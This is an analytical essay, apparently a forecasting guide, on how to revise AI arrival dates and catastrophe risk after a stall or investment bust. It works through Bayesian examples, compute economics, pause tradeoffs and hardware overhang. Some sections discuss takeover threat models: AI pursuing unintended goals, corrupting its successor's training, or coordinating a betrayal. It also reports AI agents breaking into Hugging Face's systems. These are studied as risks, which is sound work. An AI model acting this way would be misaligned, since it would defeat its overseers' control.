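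Someone who gives catastrophe a 90% chance over ten years should add about 10 percentage points instead. Their expected payout is about $15,000 for each $5,000 they spend, so they need a reason not to buy, such as a belief that catastrophe would come without warning or leave no time to spend the money. Cowen's challenge is therefore a fair test of people who are nearly certain of catastrophe soon, but not of someone whose estimate is 10%, who could sincerely hold that view and still decline the bet.

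The same arithmetic limits what anyone can learn from share prices. Investors have little to gain by working out whether the risk of extinction is 2% or 10%, so they have little reason to study the question, and prices will reflect few of their views on it. A fall in AI shares may give forecasters reason to expect advanced AI later, but it gives them almost no reason to change their estimate of how dangerous that AI would be once it arrives, unless investors were selling because of the danger.

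## Revising when advanced AI will arrive

Most people who expect advanced AI within a few years expect AI to speed up its own development. If it doesn't, they have to give more weight to slower routes and move their estimated arrival dates later. How much later depends on how much of their near-term probability came from the speed-up, so it helps to write down the fast and slow routes as separate hypotheses.

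### Five years without advanced AI

Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone is undecided between two hypotheses. In the first, research automation sustains itself, and advanced AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. Forecasters call this yearly chance a hazard rate. In the second, AI improves at its ordinary pace and the hazard rate is 3%. The median arrival date is early 2030 under the first hypothesis and 2049 under the second.

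Five years then pass without advanced AI. The probability of this is 0.8^5, or 33%, under the first hypothesis and 0.97^5, or 86%, under the second. The likelihood ratio is 33/86, or 0.38. The odds were even before, so the odds of the first hypothesis are now 0.38 to 1, which means its probability has fallen from 50% to 28%.

The new arrival curve combines the two hypotheses in these proportions:

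chance of arrival within t years = 1 − (0.28 × 0.8^t + 0.72 × 0.97^t)

The part in brackets is the chance that advanced AI still hasn't arrived after t more years. The chance that it arrives in the next year is just under 8%, down from 11.5% at the end of 2026. After five years without advanced AI, the median has moved back eleven years, from early 2034 to early 2045.

| Arrival of advanced AI | Estimate at the end of 2026 | Estimate at the end of 2031, if it hasn't arrived |
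|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2031 | 41% | 0% |
| 2032 to 2036 | 17% | 29% |
| 2037 to 2046 | 14% | 24% |
| 2047 to 2056 | 8% | 13% |
| After 2056 | 20% | 34% |

The chance that advanced AI arrives between 2032 and 2036 has gone up despite five disappointing years. The original 17% was low partly because advanced AI would probably have arrived before that period or soon after it. Lowering the 17% requires a further reason, such as evidence that the hazard rates were too high.

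### What the example leaves out

Both hypotheses assume that advanced AI will eventually arrive. A forecaster who doubts this can add a third hypothesis, that it never arrives. If they start with 45% on each of the first two and 10% on "never", five years without advanced AI change the probabilities to 23%, 61% and 16%. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% whenever advanced AI arrives, their estimate of the eventual risk falls from 9% to 8.4%.

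The example also uses only the fact that advanced AI hasn't arrived, not how close AI came in those five years. A measured stall is much stronger evidence. Suppose that in one year AI does more and more of the research but progress doesn't speed up. If this has a 5% chance under the first hypothesis and a 60% chance under the second, that year would cut the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 8% and put the median about twenty years away. The 5% and 60% already allow for advanced AI not arriving that year, so the forecaster shouldn't count its absence again.

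Hazard rates also depend on funding. If an investment bust halved both rates, to 10% and 1.5%, five years without advanced AI would lower the probability of the first hypothesis only to 39%. Slow progress is less surprising when funding is scarce, so a forecaster who forgets to adjust the rates will update too much on those years.

### Whether a stall only postpones advanced AI

Many people who worry about AI would respond to a stall by changing their dates and leaving their eventual risk alone. Their argument needs four premises:

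1. Advanced AI is physically possible.
2. People will keep trying to build it.
3. Their attempts will keep bringing them closer.
4. Nothing will stop them for good.

The first premise is strong. Human brains already do research and plan strategies, and nobody has found a physical law that would prevent a machine from doing the same. The second premise is also fairly strong. OpenAI and DeepMind set out to build general AI years before they had much to sell, and a bust would shrink their budgets without removing the reasons people want it.

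The third premise is more doubtful. A stall could mean that the present method, training larger neural networks on more data and feedback, isn't enough. People who have searched the likeliest rooms for a lost ring should be less confident of finding it in the others. Similarly, if the present method fails after companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, advanced AI becomes less likely in the following decades as well as in the next few years.

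Companies also can't easily repeat the recent growth in compute. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). That was possible because chip makers were already producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch their factories to AI. Another 1,000-fold increase would take ten years if capacity doubled every year, or 26 years if it grew by 30% a year.

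This affects where the lost probability should go. The AI Futures Project said that if advanced AI began to look further away, its uncertainty would spread over more of the later years, partly because it expects compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly then. In the example above, a forecaster could allow for this slower growth by halving the ordinary hazard rate after 2031, from 3% to 1.5%. The chance of advanced AI within the following twenty years would drop from 60% to 46%.

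Researchers can still look for other methods, as they did after the expert systems bust of 1987, and AI that falls short of advanced can help them. The search may take decades, since the boom in neural networks didn't begin until the 2010s. A delay that long would greatly lower the risk of catastrophe by 2040 but barely change the risk that one ever happens.

The fourth premise fails if governments agree on and enforce a permanent ban, or if some other disaster ends technological progress. An ordinary stall gives little reason to expect either. A bust might make a ban easier to pass, since AI companies would have less money for lobbying, but it might also make politicians think they no longer need one.

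The postponement argument is strongest when the cause is a shortage of credit, because that doesn't show whether the method works. It is weakest when companies had plenty of compute, automated most of their research and still couldn't make progress. Suppose someone has to lower their probability that advanced AI arrives before 2032 by 30 percentage points. The table gives rough judgements about how those points might be reassigned.

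| Reason for the delay | Next ten years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit shortage | 25 points | 5 points | 0 points |
| The present method fails despite plenty of compute | 8 points | 17 points | 5 points |
| A worldwide ban that may become permanent | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points |

If advanced AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe no matter when it arrives, the credit shortage leaves the eventual risk unchanged, the failed method lowers it by 0.5 percentage points, and the ban lowers it by 1.5 points.

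### How less money slows progress

AI companies use investors' money to buy or rent chips. They need the chips to train models, run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and serve the customers whose payments fund part of the next round of spending. Money also attracts researchers. If investment stops growing, compute and staff grow more slowly, and AI progress then slows too.

This makes AI more vulnerable to a bust than the internet was in 2000. People could keep joining the internet after the crash because the cables were already laid. AI companies can keep selling their existing models after a bust, but much of the improvement in AI models has depended on rapid growth in compute, which stops if nobody pays for more data centres.

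A fall in share prices doesn't have to reduce that spending, because the large cloud companies earn a lot from their other businesses, although they now borrow more than they used to. Even if companies do cut spending, the chips they have already ordered and the data centres they have started building will keep adding compute for a year or two. By then, better models may have brought investors back.

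For example, suppose AI companies' compute has been doubling every year when a bust begins. Data centres already under construction keep it doubling for another 18 months. Growth then drops to 20% a year for three years before doubling resumes. Over those three years, compute grows 1.7-fold instead of eightfold, which leaves the companies about 2.2 years behind their old path. Someone who expected advanced AI within 18 months of the bust would have little reason to change that date, while someone who expected it in five years might add as much as 2.2 years.

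The delay to AI could be shorter than the delay to compute, because companies also improve their algorithms. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that much of the recent gain in AI capabilities came from better algorithms, not just more compute (reported in IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, 2026). He discloses that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. On chips that perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. A large AI company could probably still afford that in a bust.

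McCandlish also thinks progress could keep accelerating as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger. If he is right, a bust that only prevented larger training runs would do little to delay advanced AI.

But companies need compute to discover the algorithms, and McCandlish himself stresses that compute remains an important foundation of AI research. The final training run is only a small part of the cost, since researchers first have to try many ideas that don't work. Some companies may therefore have enough money for the final run but not for the experiments that made it so cheap.

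Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt to show how much the experiments matter:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a company halves its research compute but keeps the same amount of labour, its progress slows by 27%. If it loses three-quarters of its compute, progress slows by 46%. To make up for the first cut, it would need 76% more research labour, which is difficult to add when the researchers are AIs running on the same chips. These figures assume that labour can always replace compute to some extent. If the two are strict complements, as one version of Whitfill and Wu's study suggests, the same cuts would slow progress more.

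Tadepalli applies the formula to METR's guess that AI's help accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, noting that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company also has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that extra compute brings AI's own share below half. Tadepalli infers this from Anthropic's incentives, not its accounts, but OpenAI has described its own progress similarly. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026), OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its models' ability to predict text in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

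Better algorithms have produced many of the recent gains, but companies had to pay for a lot of compute to find them. A bust like the one in the example might delay advanced AI by one to three years. The delay would be longer if companies had to sell their research chips or use them to serve customers, and close to zero if AI could already do the research with existing compute.

### Forecasts in late 2026

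The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, which is close to advanced AI as defined here. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

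These forecasters have changed their dates repeatedly. In January 2026 they expected autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026). In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, had moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the project estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in AI 2027. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

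A result that surprising is a reason to distrust the model as well as to change its inputs, and Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about where it had gone wrong. They also tried several simpler methods. One extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line and predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Another extends Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helps them and predicts one in mid-2028. Neither method assumes that automation will speed up progress further. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher could therefore hold without an intelligence explosion, but the forecast that AI will surpass experts in nearly everything before 2028 depends much more on one.

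Other forecasters who follow the same evidence are less sure. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Zvi would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. Patel (2026) defends his new expectation of superintelligence by 2030 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*.

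Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo recorded in November. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving its own software with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give that a high probability. He still thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and fold laundry with a robot at about human speed.

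Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that society will absorb AI much as it has absorbed other technologies, unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Does it assume an intelligence explosion? |
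|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | Not necessarily |
| Lifland and colleagues | 35% to 65% chance of AI that surpasses top experts at nearly everything before 2028 | Largely |
| Kokotajlo | More than 50% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Yes |
| Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 | Largely |
| Erdil | Full automation, median 2040 | Mostly not, but includes about a 20% chance of one before 2029 |
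| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | 40% chance of AGI by 2050 | Not specified |
| Narayanan | No date | No |

The milestones differ, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. Full automation, for instance, may require robots that a superhuman AI researcher could do without.

### How far a stall would move these forecasts

A stall that ruled out an explosion before 2029 would change Erdil's dates only a little. Suppose full automation would quickly follow an explosion, so that he puts about 20% on full automation arriving before 2029 and another 30% on it arriving between then and 2040. Removing the first 20% leaves 80%, so the new median is the date by which half of that, or 40 points, has accumulated. Thirty points accumulate by 2040, and if the other 10 accumulate at the same rate, the median moves from 2040 to about 2044.

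Kokotajlo would have to reassign more than half of his probability. His new median would depend on when he expects advanced AI to arrive without an intelligence explosion, which his headline forecast doesn't include. It would help anyone with a similar view to write down those dates now, before disappointment or relief can influence them. Narayanan's outlook would hardly change, because he already assumes ordinary progress.

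Recent experience is a reason not to move dates too far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) made the largest errors. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. But investment was growing throughout the period Todd studied, so the comparison is weaker evidence about how forecasters would do in a bust.

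The passing of time alone would only partly settle this dispute. Suppose someone trusts Erdil and Kokotajlo equally, and treats Kokotajlo's estimate as exactly 50%. The chance that 2029 begins without an explosion is 80% on Erdil's view and 50% on Kokotajlo's. If that happens, the weight on Kokotajlo's view should fall from 50% to 38%. It should fall much further if AI has by then been doing most of the research for a year or more without speeding it up.

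## Revising the danger if advanced AI arrives later

A later arrival date changes the eventual risk only if advanced AI would be more or less dangerous then. Many forecasters expect it to be safer if it comes later. In 2022, Lifland put the risk at 60% if it arrived in the late 2020s and 45% if it arrived after 2060. Most of the forum readers who answered the same questions also gave lower numbers for later dates, but a few gave higher ones, including one whose estimate rose from 36% to 63%.

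### Later arrival and slower progress

Suppose AI makes no progress for ten years, then goes from the level of a human researcher to far beyond any human in three months. Advanced AI arrives ten years late, but people get only three months to study the systems that matter most. Now suppose AI reaches the level of a human researcher on schedule, but then takes fifteen months instead of three to go far beyond any human. Advanced AI arrives only one year late, but people have that extra year to study systems much like the ones they are worried about.

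The extra year could be worth more than the ten idle ones. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects only moderate progress on safety before AGI exists, because researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once a company has AGI but hasn't yet deployed it widely, they can test the real system and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. The model amounts to:

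risk at launch = initial risk × (1 − g₁)^t₁ × (1 − g₂)^t₂ × …

Here g₁ is the share of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes in the first phase, t₁ is the length of that phase in years, and higher subscripts refer to later phases.

If the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year before AGI exists, ten years without AGI would lower the risk to 12%. If the yearly rate is 80% for the first three months after AGI exists and 40% for the next nine, one year of work in that period would lower the same 20% risk to 9%.

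These rates are invented for the example, and Bostrom's are also assumptions, since nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom uses the model to find the launch date that gives people alive today the longest and best lives, which is why the best pause in the model often lasts only months or a few years. A forecaster can use the shape of the risk curve without accepting that goal.

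In an online forum, two people with fairly similar estimates of the risk of extinction disagreed about how much a pause would help. One put that risk at 4% and doubted that a one-year pause would reduce it much, because safety research depends on feedback from using AI in the real world. The other put the risk of AI seizing power at 30% and thought that a well-timed two-year pause would cut it by about a half, or perhaps a third, to between 15% and 20%.

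The pause the second person had in mind would begin when AI could do all the work relevant to safety. It would stop only improvements in general ability, and companies could go on using AI and developing applications. Without the pause, people might have a few months for alignment research at that stage, with about 7% of the effort going into safety. The pause would give them two years at about 70%, which is ten times as long with ten times the share of effort, or a hundred times as much safety work.

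The case for the pause assumes that AI would otherwise go from human-level research to vastly superhuman ability in less than a year. If that step would take more than two and a half years anyway, the pause's advocate sees no need to intervene. Low returns to research effort could therefore give people ten times as long without a pause. But companies wouldn't necessarily move researchers to safety, and the share working on it might stay at 7%, so the risk should fall by less than it would with a pause.

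Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, also want a slower approach. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen argues for spreading the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one.

A credit shortage is less helpful. It holds AI at the level it has reached when the money runs out, and progress can return to full speed when investors come back. How much safety researchers learn in the meantime depends on how closely the existing systems resemble the dangerous ones. They would learn more from a stall in 2027, when they could study AI that already does a good deal of AI research, than they would have from a stall in 2022, when they would have had chatbots to study.

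### More years of research, and other dangers

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* starts with a 50% risk of existential catastrophe if superintelligent AI had arrived in 2022, and estimates that each further year of alignment research would reduce that risk by about one percentage point. The easiest problems will run out, but the number of researchers should grow, and their work should become more relevant as they learn what kind of AI they are dealing with. The essay's guess is that these effects combine into a roughly linear decline, which would bring the risk to zero after fifty years.

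Waiting also exposes people to other dangers that a well-aligned superintelligence might prevent. Nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters and similar risks add about 0.003% a year, based on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. Engineered pandemics and other new technologies add about 8% over the century, or 0.08% a year if the risk is spread evenly.

The table applies these figures to a ten-year delay. The optimist in the last column starts at 2% and expects ten years of research to remove the same fraction of the risk, one fifth.

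| | Starting at 50% | Starting at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk without the delay | 50% | 2% |
| AI risk after ten years | 40% | 1.6% |
| Other existential risks during the delay | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Total existential risk with the delay | 40.5% | 2.4% |

Delay makes the pessimist's world much safer and the optimist's slightly more dangerous. The two effects cancel out at an initial AI risk of about 4%. Someone revising a p(doom) should use only the AI risk, which falls in both columns, but someone deciding whether to welcome a stall should look at the total. (Some of the engineered pandemics could involve AI, and those belong with the dangers that need no advanced AI.)

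The figure of one percentage point a year is a guess, though according to the essay an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough. That precision is enough for the comparison with nuclear war and asteroids, but the comparison with new technologies is closer. If research removed only a tenth of a point a year, a ten-year delay would lower the AI risk from 50% to 49%, and the other risks would cancel about two-fifths of that gain.

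### Better-prepared institutions

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It tentatively concludes that an AI takeover is probably less likely in the 2035 and 2045 worlds. Governments would have years to get used to AI at around its early-2026 level, and researchers would have eight or eighteen more years to make progress in fields such as computer security.

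Forethought also expects progress near the dangerous level to be slower if advanced AI comes later. If each improvement is difficult, advanced AI will arrive later and then improve more gradually. A late intelligence explosion is also more likely to depend on building chip factories, which takes much longer than improving software. Gradual progress would help because many plans for controlling powerful AI use weaker, trusted systems to watch stronger ones, and this works best when the gap in ability between them is small.

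But a later arrival isn't safer in every respect. Two Forethought researchers separately estimated the chance that fewer than 20 people will control nearly all the world's resources within about a century, assuming AI doesn't take over.

| Full automation of AI research | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 24% | 20% |
| 2035 | 20% | 14% |
| 2045 | 25% | 20% |

Both researchers think that a coup or similar seizure of power in the United States becomes less likely with time. The first estimates that, if the United States gains a decisive lead over its rivals, the chance of one falls from 22% in 2027 to 7% in 2045. But the same researcher raises the chance that China gains such a lead from 10% to 50%, and thinks that extreme concentration of power would be more likely there. The researchers say they could easily have reached different conclusions on another day, so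 the dip in the middle is weak evidence. These figures matter only to people who count a human dictatorship as an AI catastrophe.

### Warning incidents and tests

More time gives people more chances to see AI go wrong on a small scale, but this reduces the danger only if somebody acts on what they see. A leading company has done so at least once, when OpenAI paused some of its training work after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

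In one of Bostrom's models, a new AI system's true risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. The system fails a safety test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails one test in five. By Bayes' rule, the estimated risk falls to about 20% after one pass and rises to about 80% after one failure.

Before the test, a pass and a failure are equally likely. If the company launches whatever the result, the overall risk is still 50%. If it launches systems that pass and permanently shelves those that fail, the risk drops to about 10%. The risk from real companies would probably be between these two figures, since they could fix a failed system, test it again and launch it later. A forecaster who expects slow progress to produce more warnings therefore also has to estimate how companies and governments will respond to them.

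### Surplus hardware

Delay could make AI more dangerous if computers keep improving while AI doesn't. Suppose training the first advanced AI would take $10 billion worth of today's compute, but nobody knows the right method. If the price of compute halves every two years, the training would cost about $310 million after ten years. When somebody finds the method, many more companies and governments will be able to afford it. A company with the full $10 billion could use 32 times as much compute as the method requires and skip the weaker systems that people would otherwise have learned from.

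Researchers call this a hardware overhang. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that it would let small teams that can't afford safety staff develop advanced AI, and would make agreements harder to reach because more developers would have to join. In the extreme case, anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer.

AI has already had a milder overhang, because manufacturers could switch their video-game chip production to AI after 2022. Computing capacity still took more than four years to grow 1,000-fold, because companies had to raise money and build data centres. A future overhang could play out faster, since the data centres would already exist.

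The hardware surplus would probably be largest if AI research ran out of ideas while investors kept paying for chips. An investment bust would leave a smaller surplus because it would slow the construction of new data centres. One reply to *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, an essay about what a bust would mean for safety research, estimates that a bust might leave the largest training runs around 2031 with a third of the compute they would otherwise have had. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents.) The same reply suggests that a survivor such as Google could pick up its failed rivals' researchers and half-finished data centres. A bust could therefore reduce the number of leading developers at first, even if cheaper chips later allow more to compete.

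### A less familiar method

If today's methods can't produce advanced AI, it will have to come from other methods, and it might be harder to control. Forethought suggests that the current approach may be unusually safe. Language models first learn from human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of what people value, and companies then train them to act on it. An AI that had learned everything by trying to win strategy games would not start with that understanding.

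Many current models also work through problems in words, which people can read to check the reasoning. People would lose that check if a successor reasoned in long sequences of internal numbers instead.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI trained on human writing can still do things its makers don't want. But researchers have spent years learning how such systems fail, and some of that knowledge would be useless for a very different kind of AI. If a new method removed half the benefit of ten years' research, the pessimist in the earlier table would end up at 45% instead of 40%, still below the starting estimate of 50%. The risk would rise above 50% only if the new method were more dangerous in itself or arrived with a large hardware surplus.

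### Safety work after a bust

Part of the funding for AI safety research depends on the success of the companies the research is meant to make safer. Forethought expects the AI safety community to be fairly rich if advanced AI comes soon, because the community has invested in leading AI companies. If those companies collapsed in value, the community would have less money to spend just as other donors were losing interest.

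Whether a delay makes up for this depends on its length. Suppose safety researchers now produce one unit of work a year, their output grows by 20% a year, and advanced AI is three years away. They will produce 3.6 units before it arrives. Now suppose instead that a bust halves their output, which then grows by only 10% a year.

| | Years until advanced AI | Total safety work |
|---|---|---|
| No bust | 3 | 3.6 units |
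| Bust with a two-year delay | 5 | 3.1 units |
| Bust with a seven-year delay | 10 | 8.0 units |

In this example, a bust has to delay advanced AI by almost three years before it produces any extra safety work. The typical delay estimated in the last section was one to three years, so an ordinary bust might leave the world slightly less prepared, even though it delayed advanced AI. This calculation leaves out the help researchers get from AI, which makes later work more productive and so strengthens the case for longer delays.

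Politicians could also stop listening to safety researchers after a market crash. Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that AI policy experts have earned credibility by being right that AI would progress faster than most people expected. A crash would look like proof that they were wrong, even if AI kept improving. Proposals to prevent catastrophes would be hit especially hard, because politicians won't take such risks seriously unless they believe in rapid progress. Leicht thinks companies have already secured most of the money for the next few years of computing, so AI would keep progressing while politicians focused on other issues.

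*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts much the same loss of credibility. Its author thinks people would dismiss talk of AGI risk as a trick to raise share prices, and that journals, funders and talented young people would turn away from the field. The author also argues that a bubble would mean language models aren't a path to AGI, so there would be more time to prepare. That doesn't follow, since AI companies can fail to make money from very capable systems. The essay also describes language models as slow to improve outside coding, which is out of date. Its prediction about credibility could still come true, because the public may draw the same mistaken conclusion from a crash.

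The disappointment over GPT-5 was a small version of the credibility loss that a crash could cause. Leicht reports that policymakers were soon asking what the flop meant for AI. But just over a year later, the heads of several leading AI companies were publicly supporting a slowdown, so the loss of credibility was temporary, at least among the people closest to the technology. A crash would cost ordinary investors a lot of money, and the resentment could last longer.

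Resentment could also produce stricter laws. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy research at Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator, sees a crash as a chance to reform the technology industry, according to Tech Policy Press' *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026). Leicht expects more anti-AI populism after a crash but worries that it would displace more careful policy. Rules about jobs or market power might do little to prevent a catastrophe unless they also slowed the most dangerous research.

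### Pauses that backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen further ways a deliberate slowdown can go wrong. If governments pause too early, people may decide that the pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Development may move to less scrupulous countries or into secret programmes. An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military, where there is less public oversight. Hardware and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances abruptly when the pause ends.

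*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that international restraint tends to concentrate power in whoever runs it, and that restraint can let authoritarian states gain ground. According to ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht thinks a pause wouldn't work but a coordinated slowdown might.

An accidental stall avoids some of these problems. If nobody knows how to make AI better, nobody can make progress in secret, and no world authority is needed to enforce the delay. But a stall can still come too early to be useful, discredit people who warned of danger and leave a surplus of hardware. An investment bust also doesn't stop everyone equally, because a government that pays for its own AI programme could carry on while private companies in other countries ran out of money.

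### Why 2045 is not just today plus nineteen years

There are many possible reasons advanced AI might not arrive until 2045, and some of them would make the world more dangerous. In 2022 a forum user gave the example of a frightening AI accident that leads to a 15-year ban, which ends when North Korea builds the technology. By then computers are cheaper, so AI improves faster once work resumes. Someone asked how dangerous AI would be if it arrived in 2045 will probably not think of such cases, and will instead imagine today's world with nineteen more years of safety research.

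Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10% for an arrival in the next few years. For 2045, they consider three possible histories:

| Why advanced AI took until 2045 | Probability of this history | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was difficult to build | 70% | 6% | 4.2 points |
| Governments banned it after an accident, and one of them later broke the ban | 20% | 20% | 4.0 points |
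| A major war held it back | 10% | 15% | 1.5 points |
| All histories | 100% | | 9.7% |

If advanced AI arrives late, the most likely history leading to it is much safer than an early arrival, but the average danger across all the possible histories is almost the same as for an early arrival. This is because learning that AI arrived in 2045 makes it more likely that bans or wars delayed it. This selection effect can also lower the estimated danger, since governments that had kept a ban in place for twenty years might be unusually careful when they lifted it.

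A forecaster who has watched a stall happen will know something about its cause, and should use that to adjust the conditional risk instead of relying on the 9.7% average. If AI companies had plenty of money and no legal restrictions but still made slow progress, the forecaster should put most of the weight on the first row and lower the risk towards 6%. If a war destroyed the chip factories, they should raise it towards 15%.

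### How far to move the estimate

The ranges below are rough judgements that combine the effects above, for someone who starts with a conditional risk of 10%. Anyone who disagrees about one of those effects should adjust the ranges.

| Cause of the delay | Main effects | New conditional risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low returns make progress slow throughout | More safety research and a gradual approach to the dangerous level | 5% to 8% |
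| A credit shortage lasts one to three years | A little more time, but less safety funding and political attention | 9% to 11% |
| Today's method fails and a new one succeeds twenty years later | Better-prepared institutions, but surplus hardware and less relevant research | 6% to 13% |
| Companies and governments coordinate a two-year slowdown near the dangerous level | Much more safety work on the systems that matter | 5% to 7% |
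| A ban lasts ten years and then collapses | Surplus hardware, secrecy and less cooperation | 10% to 20% |

A revised estimate of the risk from later arrival may also apply to earlier arrival. Suppose someone thinks advanced AI has an 80% chance of ever arriving and a 10% risk of catastrophe whenever it does, for an eventual risk of 8%. After a stall, they conclude that returns to research are low. They move 30 percentage points of the arrival probability to later decades and lower the risk for arrival in those decades to 7%, which brings the eventual risk down to 7.1%. But low returns would make progress more gradual whenever advanced AI arrived, including in the scenarios that make up the other 50 points. If they use 7% for those too, their eventual risk falls to 5.6%.

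## Which routes to catastrophe become less likely, stay the same or become more likely

The conditional risks in the last section combine very different events. Some routes to catastrophe require AI to improve extremely fast, such as losing control of a system that surpassed its developers within weeks. Others, such as a terrorist getting help from a downloaded model, don't require this. If automated research never speeds up AI progress, the first kind should become much less likely and the second should hardly change. Lowering the probability of every route by the same fraction would therefore lower some too little and others too much.

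### Two test questions

Forecasters can ask two questions about each route:

1. Does it need AI progress to accelerate?
2. Could it happen with models that exist now, or with steady progress from here?

A stall, as defined here, means only that automated research fails to speed up AI progress. AI would keep improving at its ordinary pace, so a route to catastrophe that needs much better AI but no acceleration would still be possible, though it would probably take longer. If a long investment bust stopped ordinary progress too, the only routes left until progress resumed would be those that existing models make possible.

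AI could take over a company's research without speeding it up, and this would still create the dangers that come from having no people in the laboratory.

### Sudden loss of control

In the darker ending of AI 2027, AI systems do AI research, improve very quickly and turn out to have goals that nobody intended. The acceleration matters because it leaves people little time between the last system they can control and the first one they can't. With ordinary progress, they would probably see several generations of systems in between, some of which would go wrong in ways they could study.

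If someone lowers their estimated chance of an explosion from 49% to 5%, as in the earlier example of low returns to research, they should cut their estimate of the risk from this route by about nine-tenths. If the cause is only a credit shortage, the explosion may still come later, so their estimate of the eventual risk should barely change.

But some dangers of automated research would remain after a stall. Chan and colleagues point out that people who no longer do the research could lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. That could happen at any speed of progress, and so could the danger mentioned earlier, that a system with the wrong goals corrupts its successor's training. Slower progress would give people more time to catch this corruption if they were still checking for it.

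People could also lose control of AI suddenly after years of slow progress. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that scenarios of sudden takeover rely on either a jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated betrayal by AI systems. A stall makes the jump less likely, but AI systems that improved gradually could still coordinate a betrayal once enough of them held important positions.

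### A decisive lead for one state or company

Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. If progress is steady, it stays six months ahead. If it automates its research and its progress becomes ten times as fast, it will have made five years' worth of ordinary progress by the time its rival automates its own research six months later. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one in this way, and that rivals who expected this might attack first.

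If automated research doesn't accelerate AI progress, competitors can catch up with the leader. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best closed ones. A four-month lead matters much less at the ordinary pace than it would if each month brought most of a year's progress.

A company or state could still gain a long lead without a software explosion. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) lists several ways: development costs could rise until only the largest developers can afford them, a leader could buy up chips or lobby for restrictions on its competitors, or a government could merge all leading AI work into one project. Forethought thinks such a merger could create a lead of many years. An investment bust might even make a long lead more likely, because bankruptcies would leave fewer rivals and a government might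 be the only buyer with money. The estimate for this route should therefore fall a lot for someone who expected the lead to come from a software explosion, but much less for someone who expected it to come from a government.

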